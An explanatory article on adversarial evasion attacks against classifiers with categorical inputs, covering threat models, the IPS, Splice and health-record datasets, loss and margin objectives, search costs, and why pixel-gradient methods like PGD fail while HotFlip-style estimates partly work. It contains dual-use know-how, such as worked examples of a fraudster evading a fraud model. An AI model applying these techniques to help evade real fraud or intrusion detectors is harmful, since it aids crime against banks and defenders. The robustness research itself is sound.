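# Adversarial attacks on classifiers with categorical features when only a few features may be changed

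## Who is the attacker, and what may it change?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier's output wrong. Most research on such attacks concerns images, where an attacker can shift the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see. Many classifiers take records whose entries are categories. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) give three examples in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*: the type of operation in an intrusion detector's log, the region and card details of a financial transaction, and the words of a sentence. An attacker can only replace such an entry with another category, not shift it slightly, and researchers usually assume that the attacker can replace only a few entries.

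### Classifiers and categorical records

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. For example, a bank's fraud model may use the labels "genuine" and "fraudulent". The bank trains it on past payments with known labels, and the model outputs a probability for each label when given a new payment. The loss is a number that is high when the true label gets a low probability. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a 90% chance of fraud, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gives a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss on the training data is low. After training, an attacker looks for an input with a high loss.

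A categorical feature is an entry that takes one of *d* values with no order or distance between them. Merchant type, for example, has values such as "pharmacy", "jeweller" and "petrol station". The bank may store these as 1, 2 and 3, but the numbers are only names, so a jeweller does not lie halfway between a pharmacy and a petrol station. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that the values are also mutually exclusive.

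Neural networks compute with numbers, so a category needs a numerical form that does not imply a false order. One-hot encoding writes it as a vector of *d* entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. With the three merchant types above, a jeweller is (0, 1, 0) and a pharmacy is (1, 0, 0). Changing the jeweller to a pharmacy alters two entries of the vector but only one feature, and the attacker's limit is on the number of features changed.

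One-hot vectors get long when there are thousands of categories, so many networks use embeddings, which give each category its own learned vector of real numbers. For example, "jeweller" might become (0.8, −1.3), though real embeddings are longer. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses 70 numbers for each category.

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time, after training, so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Suppose the fraud model would flag a payment to a jeweller, and the fraudster routes it through a shell company registered as a pharmacy. If the model now outputs "genuine", the evasion attack has succeeded with one change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards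 and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

The subject grew out of spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated it as a game between the filter and an adversary who manipulates the data to get past it. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the filter perfectly. They also defined the cost of turning a base message *x*ᵃ into *x* as Σ *a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|, where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. If every feature records whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), and every *a*ᵢ is 1, this sum is the number of changed features. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied evasion of spam and malware detectors. According to Bao and colleagues, by 2016 Papernot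 and colleagues were attacking text classifiers by choosing individual words to replace.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. For a fraud model with two labels, there is no difference. With more labels, the untargeted attack is easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Researchers can also require more than a wrong label. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the classifier misclassifies with a probability of 0.5, and they raise this threshold to 0.7 in a second set of runs to make the task harder.

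Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who may know nothing about how the system works but can submit inputs and read the outputs. For attacks on categorical records, the main practical difference is whether the attacker has access to gradients. The gradient of the loss measures how quickly the loss would change with a small change in each number that enters the network, so an attacker can use it to estimate which features are worth changing. An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient directly and must find useful changes by trying them. Bao and colleagues classify attacks this way, calling a search that needs only the classifier's confidence scores black-box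 and one that ranks features by gradient white-box.

Bao and colleagues' black-box attacker can still tell from the confidence score whether a change helped, even when the label stays the same. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell until the label flips, and they leave that case to future work.

Few fraudsters will have a copy of the bank's model. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also describe gray-box attackers, who might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or might know how the system turns raw data into features. Knowing how features are extracted matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where an attacker manipulates payments or programs and the classifier receives only the features extracted from them.

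The third part of the threat model is capability. The attacker has a budget of ε, meaning it may change at most ε of the record's *n* features, each to another of its *d* categories. The number of features in which two records differ is their *l*₀ distance, or Hamming distance. The attacker looks for the record with the highest loss within the budget. Some applications also restrict the replacements. For instance, Xu and colleagues attack a classifier of film reviews by replacing words only with synonyms that keep the grammar correct.

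Typical budgets are small. Xu and colleagues test every budget ε from 1 to 5. Bao and colleagues report results at 5 changes for intrusion logs, 6 for health records and 14 for malware reports. Each malware report has 5,000 yes-or-no features.

### Three datasets

Three collections of data come up repeatedly in this literature, and they differ a good deal in what a "change" is.

The first, IPS, is named after the intrusion prevention systems that produced it. Wang and colleagues gathered one day of records from 242,467 devices and obtained 29,641 sequences of hostile activity. Each sequence has 20 steps, and at each step the intruder took one of 1,103 malicious actions, such as exploiting a known flaw in the web framework Apache Struts. The classifier predicts the next action so that analysts can take precautions. Two of its three labels each represent an especially dangerous action, and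 the third covers everything else. A single change replaces the action at one step with a different action. To make this change in a real intrusion, the attacker would have to act differently at that step or make the log show a different action, so that the defenders prepare for the wrong move.

Once each action has its embedding, a sequence becomes an array of 20 × 1,103 × 70 numbers, or about 1.5 million. At most 1,400 of these are nonzero, because each step selects only one action. Papers describe the data differently. Xu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both give 242,467 as the number of instances, but Wang and colleagues' first-hand account gives it as the number of devices. Wang and colleagues use 21,214 sequences for training, 7,427 for testing and 1,000 for the attack experiments, a total of 29,641. Bao and colleagues also describe the three labels differently, as levels of threat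 from "common" to "urgent".

Splice is older and much smaller. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991) contains 3,190 fragments of primate DNA, each 60 letters long. When a cell makes a protein from a gene, it cuts out some stretches of the sequence (introns) and keeps the others (exons). The task is to classify the middle of each fragment as a boundary from exon to intron, a boundary from intron to exon, or neither. Nearly every position holds A, G, T or C. A few hold a code for an ambiguous reading, such as N for "any of the four", which presumably explains why Xu and colleagues count five categories per position instead of four.

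One change in Splice substitutes one letter, as a point mutation would. There is no obvious motive for fooling a splice-site detector, so the dataset is best seen as a test bed small enough for exhaustive methods. It also shows why it matters whether changes are counted in letters or columns. In the version that *Primate splice-junction gene sequences (DNA)* documents, three 0/1 columns replace each letter, for 180 columns in all. Three columns are enough for four letters if one letter is all zeros. Substituting to or from that letter then flips one column, and any other substitution flips two, although each is a single mutation.

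The third dataset, EHR, contains electronic health records from 7,314 patients. Each patient has between 4 and 200 visits, and each visit carries some subset of 4,130 diagnosis codes from the ICD-9 catalogue, which covers diseases, symptoms and abnormal findings. The classifier predicts whether the patient will suffer heart failure. Because a doctor can record several codes at one visit, a patient's record is better pictured as a grid of 200 visits by 4,130 codes than as one 4,130-valued feature per visit. Each cell in the grid is a feature with two values, present and absent, and visits that never took place appear as empty rows. One change flips one cell, which either adds a diagnosis that the patient did not receive at that visit or deletes one that the patient did.

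| Dataset | Features (*n*) | Values per feature (*d*) | One change | Possible single changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 20 steps | 1,103 actions | A different action at one step | 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 |
| Splice | 60 positions | 5 symbols | A different symbol at one position | 60 × 4 = 240 |
| EHR | 826,000 visit–code cells | 2 (present, absent) | One code added to or deleted from one visit | 826,000 |

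The same budget therefore lets the attacker change very different shares of the input in different datasets. Five changes rewrite a quarter of an IPS sequence and a twelfth of a Splice fragment. In EHR they affect well under a thousandth of one percent of the grid, but that figure understates how much the attacker can change, because nearly all the cells are empty. For a patient with four visits and two or three codes at each, five edits could alter half of the recorded history.

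### Why the limit is on the number of changes

Attacks on images are usually limited by the size of the change. The attacker may alter every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount (an *l*∞ limit) or the overall change, measured as a Euclidean distance, stays small (an *l*₂ limit). Such limits are not meaningful for unordered categories, because no two categories are closer together than any other two. If the 1,103 actions in IPS were numbered, changing action 17 to action 18 would look much smaller than changing it to action 900, but an equally valid numbering could reverse this.

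One-hot encoding removes the false order, but it also removes any measure of how large a change is. Any two different categories are exactly √2 apart. A record with *k* changed features is therefore at a Euclidean distance of √(2*k*) from the original, whichever categories the attacker picked, so an *l*₂ limit is a limit on *k*. The *l*∞ distance is even less useful, since it equals 1 as soon as any feature changes. Embeddings place categories at varying distances, but those distances are a by-product of training, and Wang and colleagues warn that even synonyms can end up far apart.

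The other reason for counting edits is the assumption that a few are easy to make or hard to notice. Xu and colleagues want the perturbation to be "un-noticeable" and cite genetics, where only a few nucleotides mutate. Wang and colleagues argue that fewer changes preserve the integrity of the data and make the attack less visible to routine data checks. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but a count gives the same weight to a swap between two nearly interchangeable actions as to a swap that would make the intrusion fail. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether an altered record still functions as intended, for instance whether modified malware still runs.

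## What exactly is being maximised?

Xu and colleagues write the attacker's problem in one line:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over *x*′ in *S*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₀ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original record, with *n* categorical features that can each take *d* values, and *y* is its true label. The loss *L* is high when the classifier's output, *f*(*x*′), gives *y* a low probability. Training adjusted the parameters of *f* to lower this loss. Those parameters are now fixed, and the attacker changes a single record to raise the loss.

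The allowed set *S*(*x*) contains every record that the attacker could validly turn *x* into. In this section it contains every combination of values, although real applications rule many of them out. ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₀ is the *l*₀ distance between the two records. The minus sign comes from numerical data and is only notation here, since categorical values cannot be subtracted. The attacker may use less than its full budget ε, or change nothing, so the maximum is never below the loss on the original record.

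### A payment with four features

Suppose a bank's fraud model uses four features of a payment, each with three possible values: country, device, merchant and card type. The model combines them into a fraud score *s* and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) as the probability of fraud, so a positive score means the label "fraud". The payment is fraudulent, so the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which equals ln(1 + e^(−*s*)). The original payment has *s* = 3, which gives a 95% probability of fraud and a loss of 0.049.

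The fraudster can replace each feature's value with either of two others. One leaves the score unchanged, and the other lowers it by 1.2 for country, 1.0 for device, 0.5 for merchant and 0.4 for card type.

These reductions add up, with one exception. Suppose the best merchant is an office supplier and the best card type is a corporate card. Together they make the payment look like a routine business purchase, which lowers the score by a further 2.5, so changing both lowers it by 0.5 + 0.4 + 2.5 = 3.4. This is an interaction, meaning that the gain from changing two features together differs from the sum of their separate gains.

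With ε = 2 the fraudster has 33 candidates. One is the original payment, 4 × 2 = 8 have one change, and 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 have two, because four features form six pairs and each feature in a pair has two alternative values. A change to an unhelpful value wastes part of the budget, so only the helpful values matter. The best single change is the country, which gives *s* = 1.8 and a loss of 0.153. The six pairs give:

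| Features changed | Score *s* | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and card type | −0.4 | 0.913 | Genuine |
| Country and device | 0.8 | 0.371 | Fraud |
| Country and merchant | 1.3 | 0.241 | Fraud |
| Country and card type | 1.4 | 0.220 | Fraud |
| Device and merchant | 1.5 | 0.201 | Fraud |
| Device and card type | 1.6 | 0.184 | Fraud |

The best attack changes the merchant and the card type. It raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.913 and lowers the model's probability of fraud from 95% to 40%. These are the two features that help least when changed alone, which will matter for greedy search.

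### A higher loss need not change the label

If the fraudster can make only one change, the best choice more than triples the loss, from 0.049 to 0.153. The model still gives the payment an 86% chance of being fraud and blocks it, so the attack fails even though it has found the change that maximises the loss.

With two labels, the goals of raising the loss and changing the label differ only when an attack achieves the first without the second. The label flips when the true label's probability drops below one half, which means the loss exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). If the highest loss within the budget is below that value, no candidate changes the label.

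With three or more labels, the record with the highest loss can keep its label while another record within the budget loses it. Suppose an attacker has three candidates, and the classifier gives them these probabilities:

| Candidate | True label | Wrong label A | Wrong label B | Loss | Best wrong label minus true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.079 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.022 | 0.04 |
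| 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.654 | −0.05 |

Maximising the loss selects candidate 1, which the classifier still labels correctly. Only candidate 2 fools it. This happens because the loss depends only on the true label's probability, and candidate 1 splits the remaining probability so evenly between the two wrong labels that neither becomes more probable than the true one.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, build the same kind of example for *K* labels. With ten labels, a correct output might give the true label 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, for a loss of 2.21. A wrong output might give the true label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51, for a loss of only 0.71. The example requires *K* to be at least three.

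They trace the problem to attacks that maximise the loss used in training. Suitably scaled, this loss is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. A defender who lowers the bound therefore limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error at 0.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier that takes a pair of numbers and assigns one of three labels. The attacker may move the point (0, −1) by a distance of up to 0.8. The move that maximises the loss is (0, 0.8), but the label stays correct. A diagonal move of the same length, about 0.57 in each coordinate, changes the label.

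How much this matters depends on the number of labels. When a classifier labels a record correctly, it gives the true label a probability of at least 1/*K*, so the loss is at most ln *K*. For the three labels of IPS and Splice, a loss above 1.099 always means a wrong label and a loss below 0.693 always means a correct one. Between these values, the label may be right or wrong. With a thousand labels, the upper limit rises to 6.9.

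Xu and colleagues' results may reflect this gap. On IPS, with one change allowed, a search for the highest loss fooled the classifier on 66.11% of records. Their own method, which draws many candidates at random and succeeds if any of them changes the label, fooled it on 67.56%. On AG's News, a collection of news items under four topics, the figures were 41.22% and 46.31%. If the search tries every single change, as its stated running time suggests, no other single change can give a higher loss than the one it finds. The extra successes could then be records on which the highest-loss change kept the label but a different change altered it. On Splice, however, both methods succeeded on about 72% of records.

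The last column of the table above suggests maximising the margin instead, which is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the true label's probability. Robey and colleagues, who compute the margin from the classifier's raw scores, prove that if the largest margin within the budget is positive, the attacker has an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. They state the result for continuous perturbations, but it holds for any set of candidates, since a record gets a wrong label exactly when some wrong label scores higher than the true one. They find the largest margin by solving *K* − 1 separate problems, one for each wrong label, and keeping the solution with the largest margin.

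*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) also uses the margin, for categorical data. It tests fake-news and intrusion detectors by searching for changes that bring the margin to zero or above, so a tie counts as a misclassification, whereas Robey and colleagues require a positive margin. In the payment example, the choice of objective makes no difference because there are only two labels. A lower score always means a higher loss and a higher margin, so the same pair of changes maximises both.

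### Aiming for a chosen label

An intruder facing the IPS classifier might carry out one dangerous action and want analysts to prepare for the other. In such a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability of the chosen label instead of the loss on the true label.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) assigns a number to each possible replacement of a feature, with 0 for "leave unchanged", so that a list of *n* numbers describes the whole attack. The attacker looks for the list with at most *m* nonzero entries that makes the chosen label most probable. The paper's *m* is the budget ε.

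Wang and colleagues also maximise the probability of a target label. Bao and colleagues maximise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label and accept any wrong label.

Maximising the chosen label's probability can also select a candidate that fails. In the table of three candidates, an attacker who wants label A and maximises its probability selects candidate 3, where A has probability 0.47. The classifier still predicts the true label, which has probability 0.52. Candidate 2 gives A a probability of only 0.40, but the classifier predicts A because every other label is less probable. The chosen label is certain to be predicted only if its probability exceeds one half. Otherwise, the attacker has to compare it with the most probable other label.

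### Looking for the fewest changes

The attacker can instead minimise the budget by looking for the smallest number of changes, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₀, that makes the classifier's label wrong. For the payment, this minimum is 2, since no single change brings the score below zero.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 implementations of attacks on image classifiers, sorts attacks into these two families. A fixed-budget attack seeks the largest error within a given budget, and a minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Researchers usually report a success rate at a chosen budget for the first kind and the mean or median size of the change for the second. These figures are hard to compare directly, but they are related. If the smallest successful attack on a record needs *m* changes, an attack can succeed on that record exactly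 when the budget is at least *m*. The success rate of a perfect attack at budget ε is therefore the share of records with *m* ≤ ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) cites this as an advantage of minimum-norm attacks, because one set of results gives the classifier's accuracy under any budget chosen afterwards.

Conversely, an attacker who can find the largest margin at any budget can find the smallest number of feature changes that alters the label by trying ε = 1, then 2, and so on until the label changes.

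A search for the fewest changes stops after changing the merchant and card type, which leaves the model's probability of fraud at 40%. With a budget of three, however, the fraudster would maximise the loss by also changing the country. The score then falls to −1.6, the loss rises to 1.784 and the probability of fraud drops to 17%.

The difference matters if the bank reviews uncertain cases by hand, because barely changing the predicted label may not be enough. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacks text classifiers by replacing single characters, counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeded a required level. When allowed to change up to 10% of a news item's characters, its strongest search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even at a required confidence of 0.9. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed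 only 4.18% of the characters on average. In an item about the township of Soweto, changing one character, from "mood" to "mooP", turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech".

Orsini and colleagues combine the two families by looking for a minimal set of at most ε changes that makes the margin nonnegative. Their formula, however, maximises the margin without favouring smaller sets. Their algorithms tend to keep the set small because they add changes one at a time and stop as soon as the label flips, but they don't guarantee the smallest possible set.

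If some changes cost more than others, the attacker can look for the successful attack with the lowest total cost instead of the fewest changes. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) solve this version exactly for website records with 30 features. Each feature has the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). Unlike true categories, these values have an order, and the attacker may only increase them. Raising a feature of the page's surface, such as its certificate, costs 1 for one step and 2 for two steps. For features such as the age of the domain, the costs are 4 and 8.

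Their algorithm, uniform-cost search, keeps a list of reachable records sorted by the attacker's cost to reach them. It repeatedly takes the lowest-cost record and submits it to the classifier. If the classifier labels the site legitimate, the search ends, and that record is the lowest-cost evasion because the search has already examined every record with a lower cost. Otherwise, the algorithm adds to the list every record that is one edit away and within the attacker's budget. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per website.

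For all four types of classifier that Allagan and colleagues tested, the median cost of evasion was 2. The cost depends on how far each feature moves, so a cost of 2 can mean moving one surface feature from −1 to +1 or moving two of them by one step each. If every edit had the same cost, the algorithm would try all single changes, then all pairs, then all triples, which works well when a few changes are enough to evade the classifier.

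### Which features, and then which values

An attacker altering a categorical record must choose which features to change and what values to give them. The maximisation problem can express these choices separately. For any set *S* of features, let *f*(*S*) be the highest loss that the attacker can reach by changing only features in *S*. The attacker then looks for the set of at most ε features with the largest *f*(*S*).

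Lei and colleagues use *f* for this set function, and Xu and colleagues use it for the classifier. *f*(*x*′) is the classifier's output for a record *x*′, and *f*(*S*) is a single number for a set of features *S*. *S*(*x*), however, is a set of allowed records.

Both versions of the problem compare the same records, so they have the same maximum. Any record within the budget differs from *x* in some set *S* of at most ε features, so its loss is counted in *f*(*S*). Conversely, any record counted in *f*(*S*) differs from *x* only in features in *S*, so it is within the budget whenever *S* has at most ε features.

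In the payment example, the inner choice for merchant and card type is among 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, including the original one. The highest loss among these is 0.913, so *f*({merchant, card type}) = 0.913. Similarly, *f*({country, device}) = 0.371 and *f*({merchant}) = 0.079. For the empty set, *f* is the original loss, 0.049.

Lei and colleagues show that *f*(*S*) never falls when *S* grows. Suppose *T* contains every feature in *S*. An attacker who can change the features in *T* can reach every record that an attacker limited to *S* can reach, so the maximum over those records is at least as large and *f*(*S*) ≤ *f*(*T*). The argument needs no assumption about the classifier. It also works for a chosen label's probability, which Lei and colleagues maximise. Wang and colleagues note the same property for their own set function.

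The definition lets the attacker change only the features in *S*, but doesn't require changing all of them. Suppose the payment had a fifth feature, time of day, whose other values both raised the fraud score. An attacker forced to change it would end up with a lower loss. Since the attacker can leave it alone, adding it to *S* doesn't reduce the maximum loss.

As a result, an attacker with budget ε needs to consider only sets of exactly ε features, provided the record has that many, because every smaller set is contained in one of them. For the payment, this means six pairs of features with nine combinations of values each. These 54 combinations cover the 33 candidates, some several times.

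The function *f* never falls as features are added, but the size of each increase can depend on which features are already in the set. Adding card type to the empty set raises the payment's loss by 0.023, while adding it to a set that already contains merchant raises it by 0.834. How well a step-by-step attack works depends on whether later additions help less than earlier ones, which does not follow from *f* never falling.

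Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, also split the attack into features and values, but their split is not equivalent to the original problem. They first choose the *k* features whose replacement with a neutral filler, such as the blank that pads short texts to a fixed length, is most likely to change the label. They then look for the best values to put in those *k* places. An exact version would judge each set of features by the best values for it, because a set can look unpromising when blanked out and still be the best one. For example, an interaction like the payment's appears only when the merchant is an office supplier and the card is corporate, so blanking both entries does not reveal it.

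### Counting changes in one-hot vectors

The budget counts changed features, but a neural network may receive the record as a one-hot vector, in which each substitution changes two entries. After *k* substitutions, the one-hot vector has moved an *l*₀ distance of 2*k*, an *l*₂ distance of √(2*k*) and an *l*∞ distance of 1. The payment has four features with three values each, so its one-hot vector has 12 entries. Changing the merchant and card type uses a budget of 2 but gives an *l*₀ distance of 4, an *l*₂ distance of 2 and an *l*∞ distance of 1.

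Papers do not always distinguish the number of changed features from the number of changed one-hot coordinates. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a character substitution as a vector with one −1 and one +1, and they give *N* substitutions a length of √(2*N*), which is the one-hot *l*₂ distance. For the budget, however, they say that *r* substitutions produce an example within an *l*₀ distance of *r*. That is correct if *l*₀ counts characters, but the distance in one-hot coordinates is 2*r*.

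Bao and colleagues define ε in words as the maximum number of categorical variables that can be modified, but their formula limits the number of 0/1 indicators that differ between the two records. Taken literally, a limit of 5 on the indicators would allow only two substitutions in an IPS sequence, since each substitution flips two indicators. The verbal definition is the better guide, because their algorithm keeps a list of changed features and stops when the list reaches ε entries. Wang and colleagues also write the limit in terms of differing indicators and describe a substitution as two flips.

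The health records don't have this ambiguity, because adding or deleting a diagnosis code flips a single indicator. Lei and colleagues avoid it by giving their list of replacement numbers one entry per feature, so the nonzero entries are exactly the changed features.

### How many candidates there are

To build a record with exactly *k* changes, the attacker chooses *k* of the *n* features and gives each of them one of its *d* − 1 other values. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose the features, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of *k* items among *n*, and (*d* − 1)^*k* ways to fill them. The number of candidates with exactly *k* changes is therefore

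C(*n*, *k*) × (*d* − 1)^*k*

For two changes to an IPS sequence, the attacker has C(20, 2) = 190 pairs of steps and 1,102² = 1,214,404 ways to fill each pair. That gives 230,736,760 candidates. The same formula for the payment and the three datasets gives:

| Changes *k* | Payment (*n* = 4, *d* = 3) | Splice (*n* = 60, *d* = 5) | IPS (*n* = 20, *d* = 1,103) | EHR (*n* = 826,000, *d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
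| 1 | 8 | 240 | 22,040 | 826,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 28,320 | about 231 million | about 341 billion |
| 3 | 32 | about 2.2 million | about 1.5 trillion | about 94 quadrillion |

An attacker with budget ε may make any number of changes up to ε, so the number of candidates is the sum of the rows up to ε, plus one for the original record. The last row usually accounts for most of the total. On IPS, the candidates with one or two changes together number less than 0.02% of those with three.

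Most of the growth in the IPS numbers comes from (*d* − 1)^*k*, because IPS has few features but over a thousand values for each. In EHR, each cell has only one alternative value, so the numbers grow only because there are more ways to choose the cells. The EHR numbers apply only if the attacker may edit every cell, including those of visits that never took place.

A computer classifying a million records per second would check every pair of changes to one IPS sequence in about four minutes. Checking every set of three changes would take 18 days. With five changes, the limit Bao and colleagues use for this dataset, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ candidates, which would take about 800,000 years to check.

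Choosing the features in advance shrinks the search but can still leave too many combinations of values to try quickly. Xu and colleagues tested a search that ranks the features by influence, keeps the top ε, and tries every combination of values for them. On IPS with ε = 2, there are 1,103² combinations, or about 1.2 million, and the search took 2,028 seconds on average. With ε = 3, there are about 1.3 billion, and the search ran for more than ten hours.

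## Why do attacks on image pixels not carry over?

An attacker cannot try every altered version of an image either. A photograph has thousands of pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so it has far more altered versions than an IPS sequence. Image attacks avoid this search by using the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel at once whether to brighten or darken it. This method relies on properties of pixels that categories lack.

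### The pixel attack step by step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the altered image in a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

The gradient ∇*L* has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. FGSM uses only the signs of these entries, moving every pixel by ε in the direction its sign gives. In image attacks, ε limits how far each pixel may move, whereas for categorical records it limits how many features may change.

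These small changes work because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it has *n* weights of average size *m*, FGSM shifts the total by ε*mn*. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the total shifts by 19.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. At ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images.

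FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image still holds after the whole step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes it as a method designed for speed rather than optimality (2016). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps instead. It usually starts from a random image within the limit and repeats three operations:

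1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient entry.
3. Project the result back into the *l*∞ ball, the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

The projection is easy because it treats each pixel separately. If a pixel started at 0.40 and ε is 0.03, and a step takes it to 0.435, the projection moves it back to 0.43.

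Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared FGSM and PGD on a small MNIST classifier with 98.63% accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 0.15, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 60.20%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 32.47%.

PGD could stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were close together. This suggests that the starting point matters little for images, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much higher maximum.

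### Where the steps fail

Suppose a payment to a jeweller is encoded as the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0), whose entries stand for pharmacy, jeweller and petrol station. If the loss gradient at this vector is (0.28, −1.14, −1.20), FGSM with ε = 0.1 produces (0.1, 0.9, −0.1), or (0.1, 0.9, 0) after clipping to the range from 0 to 1. The network can compute a loss for the clipped vector, but the vector doesn't represent a possible payment, because each payment goes to only one type of merchant.

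Adjusting ε doesn't help, because changing any feature moves the record an *l*∞ distance of 1. The only valid record in a ball with ε below 1 is the original, while a ball with ε = 1 contains every valid record. The projection step therefore either rules out every change or allows them all.

The loss at a mixture of two categories is also a poor predictor of the loss at either one. The network is trained only on whole categories, so its output at an equal mixture need not be related to its output at either category. By contrast, a pixel brightness of 0.41 is as valid an input as 0.40.

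A training experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues fits this explanation. Their strongest attack had a 98.16% success rate against an ordinary news classifier. Training on examples with noise added to the character embeddings reduced that rate to 87.43%, while training on texts with real character substitutions reduced it to 69.32%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards real substitutions because the test attack made the same kind of change.

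The limit on the number of changes causes a further problem, because the set of records it allows is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, as is true of the *l*∞ ball. If an attacker may change only one feature of a payment, they can change either the merchant or the card type. The point halfway between the two resulting records is not allowed, because it contains half of each change and so alters two features.

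To project onto the set of inputs with at most ε changed features, an attack keeps the ε features that have moved furthest and undoes the rest. This can undo useful progress on a feature that has only begun to change. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that a version of PGD with this projection is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. Their work is on images, so the difficulty can arise even with continuous inputs when an attacker may change only a few of them.

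### Estimating the effect of a substitution

The gradient is still useful for rating whole substitutions, which is how HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses it. Replacing category *a* with category *b* moves the one-hot vector along *v*, which has −1 in position *a*, +1 in position *b* and 0 everywhere else. For a short move along *v*, the loss changes by approximately ∇*L* · *v* times the length of the move. HotFlip extends this approximation to the whole substitution:

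estimated change = ∂*L*/∂*x*_b − ∂*L*/∂*x*_a

The estimated change in the loss from replacing the jeweller with a pharmacy is 0.28 − (−1.14) = 1.42. For a petrol station, it is −1.20 − (−1.14) = −0.06. We subtract the jeweller's entry because a substitution always removes the old category. Adding the petrol station would lower the loss by an estimated 1.20, but removing the jeweller would offset almost all of that.

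The estimate takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the whole gradient. From these, an attacker can rate all 22,040 single substitutions in an IPS sequence. Computing the exact losses would take a separate forward pass for each substitution.

However, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose that *t* measures the position on the line from one category (*t* = 0) to another (*t* = 1), and that the loss, relative to its starting value, is

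*L*(*t*) = −*t* + 3*t*²

The slope is −1 + 6*t*, which equals −1 at *t* = 0, so HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss is −1. The true change is *L*(1) − *L*(0) = 2, because the loss falls until *t* = 1/6, returns to its starting value at *t* = 1/3 and then keeps rising. An attacker who trusts the estimate would therefore discard a useful substitution. If the signs were reversed, so that *L*(*t*) = *t* − 3*t*², the attacker would choose a substitution that lowers the loss by 2.

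If *t* were the brightness of a pixel, the gradient of the same curve would accurately estimate the effect of a small step. For a step of 0.01, the estimate is −0.01 and the true change is −0.0097. The error is 3*t*², so a step ten times smaller has an error a hundred times smaller. PGD can shorten its steps until the estimate is accurate, but a substitution always moves *t* the full distance from 0 to 1.

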